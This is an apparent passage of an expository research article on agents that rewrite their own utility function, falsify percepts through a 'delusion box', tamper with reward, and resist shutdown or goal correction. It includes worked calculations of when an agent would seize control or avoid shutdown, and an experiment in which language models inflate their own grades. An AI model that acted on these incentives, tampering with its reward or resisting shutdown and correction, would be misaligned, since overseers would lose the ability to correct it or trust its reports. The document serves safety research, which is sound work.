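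The risk of failure can also deter the agent. Suppose that the command works with probability p and otherwise crashes the agent, leaving it with 0 from then on. Rewriting is then worth 10p, so the agent tries it if p is above 0.6. The prospect of having the old function restored is less of a deterrent. If the designer will restore it after ten steps and remove the bug, rewriting is still worth about 8.6, because the agent gets 1 instead of 0.6 for ten steps and then returns to chess no worse off than if it had never rewritten itself.

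The LessWrong wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* mentions the danger of accepting an offer that does not exist. An agent that makes itself unable to act and then gets no reward has done very badly. This is a real risk when the reward comes from outside the agent. An agent that has successfully installed the constant utility function does not face this risk, because that function assigns the maximum value even to permanent inactivity.

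If the agent is unsure what the command does, it has to weigh the chance that the command works. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, make a similar calculation for a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own percepts, including its reward. Let P be the probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step, since the agent gets 1 if the box exists. Not using it gives at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), or about 0.71 if r̄ is 0.6.

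This bound is cautious. An agent that can try a suspicious command once and then return to its game needs much less confidence. If the chess agent tries and fails, it loses one step, returns to honest play and gets 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If it succeeds, it gets 10. Trying is better than honest play if the probability of success is above about 0.13. Ring and Orseau assume that their agent has explored enough to become as confident as it needs to be.

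An agent that believes the command has no chance of working has no reason to submit it. But it may do so by accident and discover the benefit, as the learner tested by Opryshko and colleagues did with the switch.

### What "if and only if" covers

The abstract of the 2016 paper concludes that the possibility of self-modification is "harmless if and only if" the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of self-modification and uses the current utility function to evaluate the future. Everitt and colleagues support this with three theorems, which together cover every combination of the two conditions:

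| Function that scores the future | Agent foresees how edits change its choices | Agent does not foresee this |
|---|---|---|
| The current one | Theorem 16: later policies remain optimal by the initial utility function | Theorem 15: the agent is indifferent between edits |
| The one held at each step | Variant of Theorem 14: rewriting is optimal | Theorem 14: rewriting is optimal |

The "if" part rests on Theorem 16. If an agent meets both conditions and starts with an optimal policy, then every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the initial utility function. The paper concludes that such an agent "will not self-modify", but the theorem is slightly weaker. It allows edits that make no difference to how well the agent acts, such as replacing the chess function with one that assigns half as much utility to every history. It also covers only the histories the agent reaches, so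 a later policy might act badly in situations that never arise.

The "only if" part is harder to defend as a universal claim. Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent has no preference between edits, so it might make a disastrous one or none at all. Theorem 14 shows that a hedonistic agent has an optimal policy that rewrites its goal, and that policy may play terrible chess because ǎ can be any world action. In both cases, Everitt and colleagues conclude that some optimal policies perform arbitrarily badly. This rules out a guarantee of safety, but it does not show that every such agent will do harm. For example, a hedonistic agent with only one utility function to choose from is safe from utility rewriting, even if it also lacks foresight and so meets neither condition.

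A hedonistic agent can also rewrite itself without harming its designer. For example, it can install a utility function that gives 1 whenever its latest move is the one the best chess policy prescribes, and then follow that policy. This plan is worth 10 to the agent, like any other optimal rewrite, and the designer still gets the best possible chess. But the hedonistic value function gives the agent no reason to prefer this plan to one in which it resigns every game.

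The table also omits value functions that mix the two ways of scoring. Consider an agent with foresight that scores each future step by the average of its current function and the one it will hold then. If best play earns 0.6 by the chess function, the highest possible score is (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 per step, or 8 in total. The agent can reach 8 by installing the function that rewards the best chess policy, because its successors will then follow that policy to satisfy their new function. If it installed the constant function and its successors neglected the game, it would get only (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 per step, or 5 in total. This agent rewrites its goal and relies partly on later functions, but it does not play worse chess. The "only if" claim therefore holds for the designs in the table, but not for every possible value function.

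The "if" part has a limitation too, because Theorem 16 assumes that the agent always takes the best action. Tětek and colleagues studied agents that meet both conditions but may choose an action whose value falls short of the best by up to a small amount, ε. In the worst case, such an agent's loss of future value at step t can reach

ε/γᵗ⁻¹

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, this bound grows tenfold about every 22 steps and reaches 10, everything the agent could lose, by step 67. The growth comes from discounting. An edit that will ruin the agent's play far in the future costs it very little by its present calculation, so the edit can fall within the margin of error even though the eventual loss is large.

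Errors of knowledge do not build up in this way. Tětek and colleagues find that the ability to self-modify does not increase the worst-case loss of an agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or the wrong discount factor. Such an agent will not make an edit that looks harmful by its own nearly correct standards. These worst-case results do not imply that every imperfect optimiser will deteriorate exponentially. But they mean that an agent can foresee the effects of its edits, judge them by its current utility function, and still lose its goal through a series of small mistakes.

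## How utility rewriting resembles wireheading and how it differs

The chess agent gets the highest possible score by replacing the function that scores its games. It could also keep that function and get the same score by falsifying the information it receives. If the interface reports a reward of 1 at every step, the original chess function returns 1 at every step. Many authors call both methods wireheading, although a design that prevents one may not prevent the other.

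### Where an agent can interfere with its score

An agent's score comes at the end of a chain of causes. For the chess agent, the chain starts with the position on the board. The interface turns the position into a percept, the utility function turns the percept into a number, and the agent tries to maximize the total of these numbers. The designer wants the agent to influence the chain only at the start, by playing well.

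| Link | What the chess agent could do there |
|---|---|
| World state | Win games, as the designer intends |
| Percept | Make the interface report a win that did not happen |
| Utility function | Install the constant utility function |
| Score | Overwrite the number in memory |

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) gives examples of agents tampering with the percept, the reward function and the reward itself. A surveillance agent rewarded for seeing little crime could falsify its percept by short-circuiting its cameras. An agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer could write its own update with a reward function that always returns the maximum. An automated system administrator could notice that one variable in the computer's memory always matches its reward, raise that variable directly, and then encrypt the whole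 system so that nobody can lower it again. Changing the reward itself affects only the step at which it happens, whereas changing the reward function can affect every later reward.

An agent can also score well in unwanted ways without interfering with any link. In the video game CoastRunners, an agent learned to steer its boat in a small circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The game counted the points correctly, but they were a poor measure of racing. It is harder to say whether a cleaning robot is tampering if it earns reward for seeing no dirt and points its camera at a clean part of the room. Everitt and colleagues (2021) count a change in the relation between world and percept as tampering only if it goes beyond what the designer intended, because a robot must be free to turn its camera.

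### The delusion box

The name "wireheading" goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. When a rat pressed a bar, a wire carried current to the reward centre of its brain, and some rats neglected to eat so they could keep pressing. Ring and Orseau's delusion box gives an artificial agent a similar opportunity. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the analogy precise for agents that learn from reward, because the agent's action raises the reward directly, as the rat's did.

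The box sits between the world and the agent. The world sends out a true percept, and the box converts it into the percept that the agent receives:

received percept = d(true percept)

Here d is a program that the agent writes. Each action in Ring and Orseau's model therefore pairs a program for the box with an action in the world, much as each action in the 2016 model pairs a world action with a utility function. At first, d passes every percept on unchanged. The program is not an input to the world, so the world does not react to the agent's use of the box.

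Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the delusion box. The reinforcement-learning agent would, because its utility is the reward in its latest percept. It writes a program that replaces that reward with 1.

The agent may not be certain that the box exists. By the earlier calculation, using the box earns at least P per step, where P is the probability that it exists, and not using it earns at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), where r̄ is the average reward without it. The first amount is larger when P × (2 − r̄) > 1, so the agent uses the box once

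P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that earns nothing without using the box will use it once P exceeds 0.5. One that averages 0.9 without it needs P to exceed about 0.91. Success at chess therefore raises the threshold, but the threshold stays below 1 as long as the agent's honest reward does. The calculation overstates the threshold because it assumes a perfect reward whenever there is no box. If honest play earns 0.6 whether or not the box exists, the agent should use the box once P exceeds 0.6, rather than 0.71.

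The goal-seeking agent gets utility 1 once, when its percepts show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose the goal is to see a message announcing checkmate. The box can produce the message in one step, while an honest win takes ten. Forging the message is worth at least P × 2⁻¹ and winning is worth 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent will forge it if P exceeds 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002). The agent needs very little evidence for the box because it discounts delay so steeply.

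The prediction-seeking agent gets utility 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next percept. The real world is hard to predict, so the agent programs the box to produce a simple sequence instead. Ring and Orseau argue from the fact that a good predictor makes roughly −log₂(p) errors before it settles on a hypothesis it initially gave probability p. If the agent gave probability 1/8 to there being a box of some kind, it becomes convinced of that after about 3 errors. If it gave probability 1/1,000,000 to the exact world it inhabits, it identifies that world after about 20 errors. It will therefore discover the box, and stop looking at the world, long before it understands the world.

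The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible. The agent learns nothing about the world beyond the box from percepts it writes for itself, so using the box constantly would keep it from ruling out more hypotheses. Ring and Orseau conclude that this is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed, and that it may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that this argument assumes the agent cannot already predict the world and the box cannot generate all percepts at random with equal probability. Random noise is also unpredictable, so a box that produced it might attract this agent. A knowledge-seeking agent would also be a poor choice for most jobs. For example, it would have no interest in winning at chess once it had learned all it could from the game.

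Agents that use the box lose different amounts of information. The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify the reward and leave the rest of the percept intact, so it still sees the board. Ring and Orseau find that it may use what it sees to protect itself, and can come to act like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace their percepts, so they can no longer see the world.

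### What "wireheading" covers

The delusion box and the constant utility function have the same appeal for the chess agent. With γ at 0.9, the box's reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 by the chess function, and the constant function is worth 10 to a hedonistic agent whatever reward it receives. Both also remove the chess agent's reason to play good chess. In their 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues nevertheless give them separate names. They define wireheading as subverting the evidence or reward that comes from the environment, and state that it "is not a form of self-modification". By this definition, using the delusion box is wireheading, while installing the constant function is self-modification.

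The 2021 paper classifies these problems differently. It calls any inappropriate influence on the installed reward function "reward function tampering", which includes wireheading and interference with the feedback that trains the function. It classes the delusion box as "RF-input tampering", where RF stands for reward function. Its use of "wireheading" therefore covers a rewritten reward function but not the delusion box, which nearly reverses the 2016 usage, where the word covered false percepts but not a rewritten goal. The 2021 paper also mentions that other authors use the word for similar problems in general.

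Part of the disagreement comes from where each model places the program that computes the reward. Suppose the chess agent patches the interface to award 1 for every move. In the 2016 model, the reward is part of the percept and the utility function takes it as input, so the patch falsifies a percept. In the 2021 model, the program that computes the reward is the reward function, so the same patch tampers with that function. The two papers can therefore describe the same act in different terms.

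Recent work has not settled on either usage. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulating the measurement process, including how rewards "are computed or observed", which covers manipulating either the function or the percept. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) quotes a description of wireheading as shortcutting a reward sensor, but also cites the 2021 distinction between the function and its input.

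A reader who calls every trick in the chain wireheading could mistake the 2016 paper's result about current-utility agents for a solution to all of them. One commenter on the LessWrong post *clarifying wireheading terminology* drew roughly this conclusion, and proposed grouping most kinds of wireheading together because an agent that evaluates its plans with its current values would reject them all. Another replied that this depends on the current values, since they might favour a future in which the agent has tampered with its reward. The first commenter then added that the values must apply to the hidden state of the world in the agent's model. This requirement is a second solution, which works at a different link in the chain.

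### Why one cure is not enough

A current-utility chess agent whose utility function is still the latest reward values honest play at 6 if it earns 0.6 per step and γ is 0.9. If it installed the constant function and stopped trying to win, it would earn only 0.1 per step. That future is worth 1 under the chess function, so the agent refuses the edit. But if it can make the interface report a reward of 1 at every step, that future is worth 10 under the chess function. The agent will therefore falsify its percepts, because it judges futures by its current utility function.

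Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their result does not stop the agent from modifying the chessboard program to give high reward when it isn't winning. Ring and Orseau likewise say that the Gödel machine can use the delusion box without rewriting anything.

The 2021 paper illustrates the problem with another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid. The agent sees only four tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can step on a particular tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to part of a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. The reward function never changes, so judging the future by the present one makes no difference. The fake diamonds hide the real tiles, which may deter an agent that needs to see where it is going.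 If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that camera without blocking its own view.

Conversely, an agent can resist wireheading and still rewrite its utility function. Suppose a chess agent's utility depends on the real position on the board, as far as the agent can infer it. A false report of victory gains it nothing, because it knows the report is false. But if the agent is hedonistic, it is still subject to Theorem 14, which holds for any initial utility function. The agent will install the constant function that assigns utility 1 to every position, including lost ones.

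| The chess function depends on | Hedonistic agent | Current-utility agent |
|---|---|---|
| The reported reward | Can reach the maximum by either method | Falsifies the reward but keeps its goal |
| The real position, as inferred | Rewrites its goal | Has no reason to do either |

Everitt and colleagues find the same limit in reward functions that depend on the entire record of actions and percepts. In principle, such a function could withhold reward from an agent whose record shows that it has visited the fake-diamond tile, but this no longer works once the agent has replaced the function.

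### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

The bottom right cell of the table requires a utility function that depends on the world rather than on the percept. An agent has no access to the world except through its percepts, so Hibbard proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first uses its history to infer a model of its environment, including the parts it cannot see. It then applies the utility function to the state of that model. Usually the agent will be unsure of the state, so the utility of a history h is an average over the possible states z:

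u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z)

Hibbard gives the example of a dog owner whose dogs are out of sight, probably resting in the kitchen. The owner cares about their happiness and judges it by a mental model of what they are doing. Falsely believing the dogs are content would not make them any happier, so the owner has a reason to avoid being deceived.

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the agent observes a switch that is either on or off. The switch keeps its setting for four steps, and then its next setting is random. At each step, the agent guesses the switch's setting at the next step and gets utility 1 if it is right. An agent that watches the switch can be certain of three guesses in four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875.

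The agent can also overwrite what it sees. Hibbard's utility function compares each guess with the switch in the agent's model, so an agent that overwrote its view would lose track of the switch and average a utility of only 0.5. The agent therefore keeps observing the switch. If the utility function compared each guess with the percept instead, the agent could make the percept always show "on", always guess "on", and average 1.

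This works only if the model distinguishes the switch from the percept. Hibbard explains how the agent could learn the difference during an initial training period. If the agent overwrites the percept for a step or two and then stops, the percept usually returns to its earlier value, so something else must have stored that value.

Hibbard admits that two examples do not prove the approach works in general. The incentive to keep observing also disappears in a fully predictable world. If the switch followed a fixed pattern, an agent that had learned the pattern could guess correctly without observing it, so falsifying its percepts would neither help nor hurt it.

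A more practical difficulty is that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a description to match against the model it learns. For example, if a function gives 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent must find both John Smith and his health in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or must keep searching. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) think this matching may be very hard when the model is a neural network whose internal states people cannot read, or when the goal is as vague as making humans happy.

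The meaning of those internal states can also change. The 2021 paper gives the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in one possibility as (0.9, 0.1). A retrained model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function that still read the numbers in the old way would then encourage the opposite behaviour. Both models could be accurate, and the error would be in how the reward function reads them. Hibbard's 2013 note answers a related worry by saying that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair reply about inaccurate models, but it doesn't address this case.

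Everitt and Hutter add that a utility function about the world can still assign high utility to wireheading, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. For example, the function might give 1 to every state in which the reward sensor reads 1. To rule this out, the function must depend only on the world outside the sensors, which again requires the designer to distinguish the sensors from the rest of the world in the agent's model.

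### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter wanted to avoid wireheading without making the designer write the utility function by hand. In their proposal, value reinforcement learning, the agent starts with several candidate utility functions and a probability for each. A person or program with the true utility function rewards the agent, and the agent treats each reward as evidence about what that function is. Tampering with a sensor can change the evidence but not the true function.

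This is not enough by itself. Suppose that rewards run from −1 to 1, and that the chess agent can bring about either a neutral position or a lost game. It has two candidates:

| Candidate | Neutral position | Lost game | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 0 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Losing is good | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The agent could lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to report 1. Only the second candidate utility function gives 1 to a lost game, so the agent would conclude that losing is good and value the plan at 1. Both candidates value the neutral position at 0, so the agent prefers to lose. As in utility rewriting, it ends up with a goal that is easier to satisfy, although it has edited only its evidence. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further constraint, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does.

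Their constraint compares two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s, allowing for anything it has done to its sensors. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of s is r, according to the candidates. The agent may take an action only if, for every reward r and every state s that could result,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

If the agent loses and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, it is certain to observe that reward, but the reward has a probability of only 1/3 under the candidates. The constraint therefore forbids the plan. Losing with an unaltered sensor is allowed, but it has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

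Under this constraint, the value of an action simplifies to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where the sum covers all states s and candidates u. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula, so the agent cannot gain by falsifying it. It can still learn from the rewards it gets. What it cannot do is choose an action because it expects the result to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing the milk tells you that it is there, but deciding to look does not.

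The agent only has to compare two of its own probabilities, so the designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as wireheading or find the sensors in the agent's model. Everitt and Hutter tested this in a simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four settings of the reward sensor. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward, 3. In most versions of the simulation, the constrained agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

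The theorem covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work. It also assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate. For a small set of candidates, a designer can ensure this by calibrating the agent in a few states known to be safe, and two such states were enough in the simulation. Everitt and Hutter do not know of a robust method for larger problems, or how much harm a slight mismatch would do.

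Even an exact match does not guarantee that the sensor works. In the neutral position, where both candidates give 0, a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies the constraint. The agent has no incentive to break its sensor this way, but it might do so by accident. A worse problem arises if one candidate equates utility with whatever the sensor reports. This candidate fits every reward, so no evidence can count against it, and it favours wireheading directly. Everitt and Hutter hope such candidates will start with too little probability to matter.

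## What the agent does after the rewrite

Once the chess agent has installed the constant function, no move on the board is better than any other. With γ at 0.9, winning, resigning and submitting nonsense are each worth 10, as long as the agent keeps the function. But the agent's action also sets its next utility function, and it prefers to keep the constant one, because going back to the chess function for one step would be worth only 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6.

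The agent's actions therefore depend on how its program breaks ties, which the value function does not specify. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties arbitrarily, while Ring and Orseau have their agents take the first option in alphabetical order. A chess agent that took the first option would submit the same string forever. One that chose at random would submit gibberish, and one that kept its old behavior unless it found something better would keep playing good chess. All three are optimal, and none has a reason to harm anyone, although the random one could do damage by accident if it controlled more than a chess interface.

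### The survival-agent warning

Everitt and colleagues nevertheless consider the hedonistic agent the most dangerous of their three types. In the worst case, it "only cares about surviving to continue enjoying its deluded rewards". They call this a survival agent and compare it to a computer virus, which is very simple but can still be hard to stop. They also describe a more benign failure, in which the agent does not care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open exactly when each outcome would occur.

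Those conditions cannot arise in their model, so a rewritten agent has nothing to protect itself from. A percept follows every action, so no history ever ends. The model can represent a shutdown by the designer only as an endless run of blank percepts, at best, and the constant function gives 1 to each of them. Only the agent can change its utility function.

The warning therefore also assumes that someone can switch the agent off or edit it, and that the agent gives a lower score to the steps that follow. The agent chooses its actions while it is still on, by forecasting the future, so the second assumption depends on how it scores the forecast steps after shutdown. If it applies "return 1" to them, each scores 1 and shutdown doesn't lower its total. If it counts only the steps at which it is running, it loses the score from every step after shutdown.

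### What it is worth to prevent shutdown

Suppose that after each step there is a probability p that someone switches the agent off for good, and that it scores 0 from then on. The rewritten agent gets 1 now and has a chance of 1 − p of continuing, so

V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ at 0.99 and p at 0.01, this is about 50. Without the risk it would be 100, so preventing shutdown is worth about 50 to the agent. A less patient agent gains much less from preventing shutdown. With γ at 0.9 and the same p, the value is 9.2 with the risk and 10 without it.

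The same formula appears in work on agents that have ordinary tasks. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an agent that earns a fixed reward at each step and can end the risk of shutdown by seizing control from people. Seizing control always succeeds, but the agent loses its reward for that step and a further amount. With γ at 0.99 and p at 0.01, it will accept a further loss of up to 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With γ at 0.5, it will not seize control even if the risk of shutdown is 50% and there is no further loss, because the reward it gives up now outweighs the later gain.

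Neither deterrent works on the rewritten chess agent. It scores 1 on every step, including the one at which it resists, so with γ at 0.5 and a 50% risk it still gains by resisting (2 against 1.33). Resistance also cannot be costly in Saklakov's sense, because the constant function gives 1 even to a future in which the struggle has destroyed everything except the agent. The agent can lose by resisting only if that makes shutdown more likely. Let q be the probability that an attempt fails and leads to immediate shutdown, and suppose that success removes the risk permanently. With γ at 0.99 and p at 0.01, the attempt is worth 100 − 99q, so the agent will resist if q is below about 0.5. With γ at 0.9 and the same p, it will resist only if q is below about 0.09.

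An honest chess agent also has a reason to prevent shutdown. If it earns 0.6 per step, the risk of shutdown lowers its value from 60 to about 30. Rewriting raises the loss from about 30 to 50. It also lets the agent guard its power supply without giving up any reward, whereas an honest agent loses chess reward whenever it spends a move on this.

The threat of shutdown could also keep a rewritten agent playing well. If the designer switches off only agents that play badly, the rewritten agent can get close to 100 by playing well. It will do that if playing well leaves a smaller risk than disabling the switch, and a designer who watches only the games will not notice that the agent's goal has changed.

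### If someone restores the old goal

An outside edit threatens the agent much less than shutdown does, provided the agent can rewrite itself again. Suppose that at each later step there is a 1% chance that the designer restores the chess function, and that the agent needs one step to replace it. The agent then scores 0.6 instead of 1 on that step. With γ at 0.99, the expected loss over its whole future is about 0.4, compared with 50 for the same risk of shutdown.

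The agent has more reason to resist if the designer also fixes the bug, because it would have to play honest chess from then on, which is worth 60. A 1% chance of this at each step lowers the rewritten agent's value from 100 to about 80. So the agent would give up a good deal to prevent a permanent correction, though little to prevent a temporary one. The agent would have no reason to resist if the designer installed another utility function that it could fully satisfy.

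Orseau and Ring later described agents whose environment computes them and can modify them, which allows edits of this kind. Their earlier work on the delusion box, which lets an agent falsify its own percepts, included an environment that could overwrite the agent's code. That work also contains the closest thing to a proof of the survival-agent warning.

### When a reward-seeker acts like a survival agent

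Ring and Orseau define a survival agent as one whose utility is 1 while its code is the same as at the start and 0 otherwise. According to their Statement 6, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent under certain conditions.

Those conditions are quite restrictive. The agent's code can take only two forms, the original and a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to report a reward of 0. The agent can falsify its reward and still receive true information about the world. It also knows from the beginning how its environment works, so it does not have to learn.

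While its code is intact, the reinforcement-learning agent does best by programming the box to report a reward of 1. If the environment has replaced the code with the simpleton, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the two agents' utilities are equal at every step. Both agents also look equally far ahead, so they choose the same actions.

The simpleton's reward of 0 plays the same role as the score of 0 after shutdown in the calculation above. If the simpleton left the box reporting 1, the reinforcement-learning agent would have no reason to avoid becoming one, but the survival agent still would. The argument also assumes that the agent cannot undo the change to its code. Ring and Orseau suggest that the result holds more widely, "under reasonable circumstances", but they argue for this without proving it.

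The rewritten chess agent is in a similar position to the reinforcement-learning agent in Statement 6. It gets the maximum while it is intact, and it can still see its surroundings, because changing its utility function doesn't change its percepts. Agents that have to falsify everything they see are worse at protecting themselves. Ring and Orseau expect that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, before turning to the box. An agent that seeks correct predictions has a harder choice, because watching for danger exposes it to events it may fail to predict.

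### How the utility scale affects self-preservation

In all of these calculations, being switched off is worth 0 and running is worth more, but that ordering depends on the scale. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that shifting the scale can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

Martin and colleagues studied AIXI and related agents. Some of the programs that AIXI considers as possible environments eventually stop, so its probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1, say 0.99. The researchers interpret the missing 0.01 as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that for an agent that maximises value, dying is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0.

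An agent that knows its environment will not take an action that leads to certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Adding the same amount to every reward normally does not change what an agent does, but here it does, because the value of death stays at 0 while all other values change.

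For a rewritten agent, only the top of the scale matters, because that is what it gets at every step. With γ at 0.99, the results are:

| Utility scale | Score per step after rewriting | Value of running forever | Value of shutdown | Rewritten agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | Avoids shutdown |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Is indifferent |
| −2 to −1 | −1 | −100 | 0 | Seeks shutdown |

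A designer could therefore make the rewritten agent indifferent to shutdown by using a scale from −1 to 0. But the agent would then earn −0.4 per step for honest chess instead of 0.6, for a total of −40, so it would prefer shutdown to chess even before it found the bug.

Some researchers have tried to make use of this preference. Martin and colleagues suggest that an agent designed to seek death would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal and putting an obstacle in the way. For example, the shutdown button could be in a safe that the AI can open only by cracking a code, and people could offer it access in return for work. If it learned to crack the code, it would switch itself off. Both groups acknowledge that such an agent could be dangerous.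 Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI with access to a bomb, which it uses to destroy itself and a large part of the population.

The value of 0 for death is open to question. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that AIXI's missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and examine a cautious rule that assumes the worst possible continuation. That continuation scores 0 forever under the chess function, the same as death, but 1 at every step under the constant function. An agent that followed this rule would therefore have a reason to avoid missing probability while it played chess and would lose that reason when it rewrote itself, which is the opposite of what the survival-agent warning predicts.

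### When the machine is idle and when it is dangerous

A rewritten agent has no reason to resist shutdown if it scores the time after shutdown as highly as the time before, or if it does not know that anyone can switch it off. If it knows this but cannot prevent shutdown, it is harmless in practice. It may then sit idle, as Eurisko did overnight.

An agent may also underestimate the danger. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI becomes more confident that it is safe the longer it survives, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts out thinking that a safe environment and one with a 1% risk of death per step are equally likely. If it survives 500 steps, it gives the risky environment a probability of only about 0.7%, even if it is actually in that environment. But it may still believe that actions it has never tried would kill it.

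General arguments that AI systems will resist shutdown have similar gaps. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. This objection has little force against a rewritten agent, which has no other goals that self-preservation could conflict with. The paper also objects that a tendency to avoid shutdown is not enough to show that catastrophe is likely, because the agent must have that tendency in situations where its actions would be catastrophic. This second objection does apply to a rewritten agent. A chess program that can only submit strings might try to talk its designer out of switching it off, while one with internet access could copy itself elsewhere.

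If the agent does have the means, it may never have a reason to stop its efforts, which Goldstein and Robinson call "entrenchment". An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips will keep working after it has made them, because it can never be certain that it has succeeded, and making or checking more paperclips will always raise the probability that it has. They derive this from three assumptions: the agent maximises expected utility, it never gives a possible event a probability of zero, and it gains utility only from reaching its goal. Similarly, if γ is 0.99, an agent that has reduced its risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.01% per step can still gain about 1 more in utility.

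*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an agent that takes control of its own reward. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen expects such an agent to use ever more energy to protect its sensors, even against an unlikely comet strike, until it competes with people for the energy they need to grow food. Unlike a drug addict, it would still plan as well as before. The rewritten chess agent would have the same reason to protect the computer that stores its constant function, but it would not need to protect its sensors, because the function does not depend on them.

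Ring and Orseau's survival agent can be much less ambitious. In some environments it stops exploring because it has come to believe that a certain action leads to the deletion of its code. It never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the danger had passed. Goldstein and Robinson also allow that an agent may eventually be unable to raise its chances of survival any further. An imperfect maximiser might stop sooner. For example, if it ignored gains smaller than 0.01 and γ were 0.99, it would stop once the risk of shutdown had fallen to about one in a million per step.

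## Experiments on systems that control their own score

The chess agent plans perfectly with a value function that somebody wrote down, whereas a language model learns to produce text from a huge body of examples and contains no such formula. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, and sometimes a model's own output sets its reward, so researchers can test whether a system that controls its score still does its task.

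### Models that grade their own work

David Africa and Hans Ting ran a test of this kind in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, published in November 2025. They used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have about 8 billion and 7 billion adjustable parameters. The tasks were to decide whether a film review is positive, to do single-digit arithmetic, and to summarise a news article in one sentence. Each model trained under three conditions:

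| Condition | What the model produces | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An answer | An external grade |
| "Honest" | An answer, then a grade for it | An external grade |
| "Selfgrade" | An answer, then a grade for it | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so any difference in their results must come from the link between grade and reward, not from self-grading itself.

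Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, the training program compared the reward with a running average of earlier rewards. A reward above that average made the model more likely to produce the same answer and grade again, and a reward below it made the model less likely to do so.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. When the reward came from an external grade, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the self-grade was the reward and 0.55 when the training program ignored the self-grade. More than half of the inflation therefore occurred without any incentive, and using the self-grade as the reward added about 0.37.

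Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to overconfidence, but some of it may come from the external grade. They scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference text, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the ignored self-grades showed almost no inflation or were too low.

When self-grades determined the reward, grade inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that honest work has a lower expected reward on an ambiguous task, which makes a guaranteed maximum more attractive. The comparison between tasks is not quite fair because inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.2, however strong the incentive.

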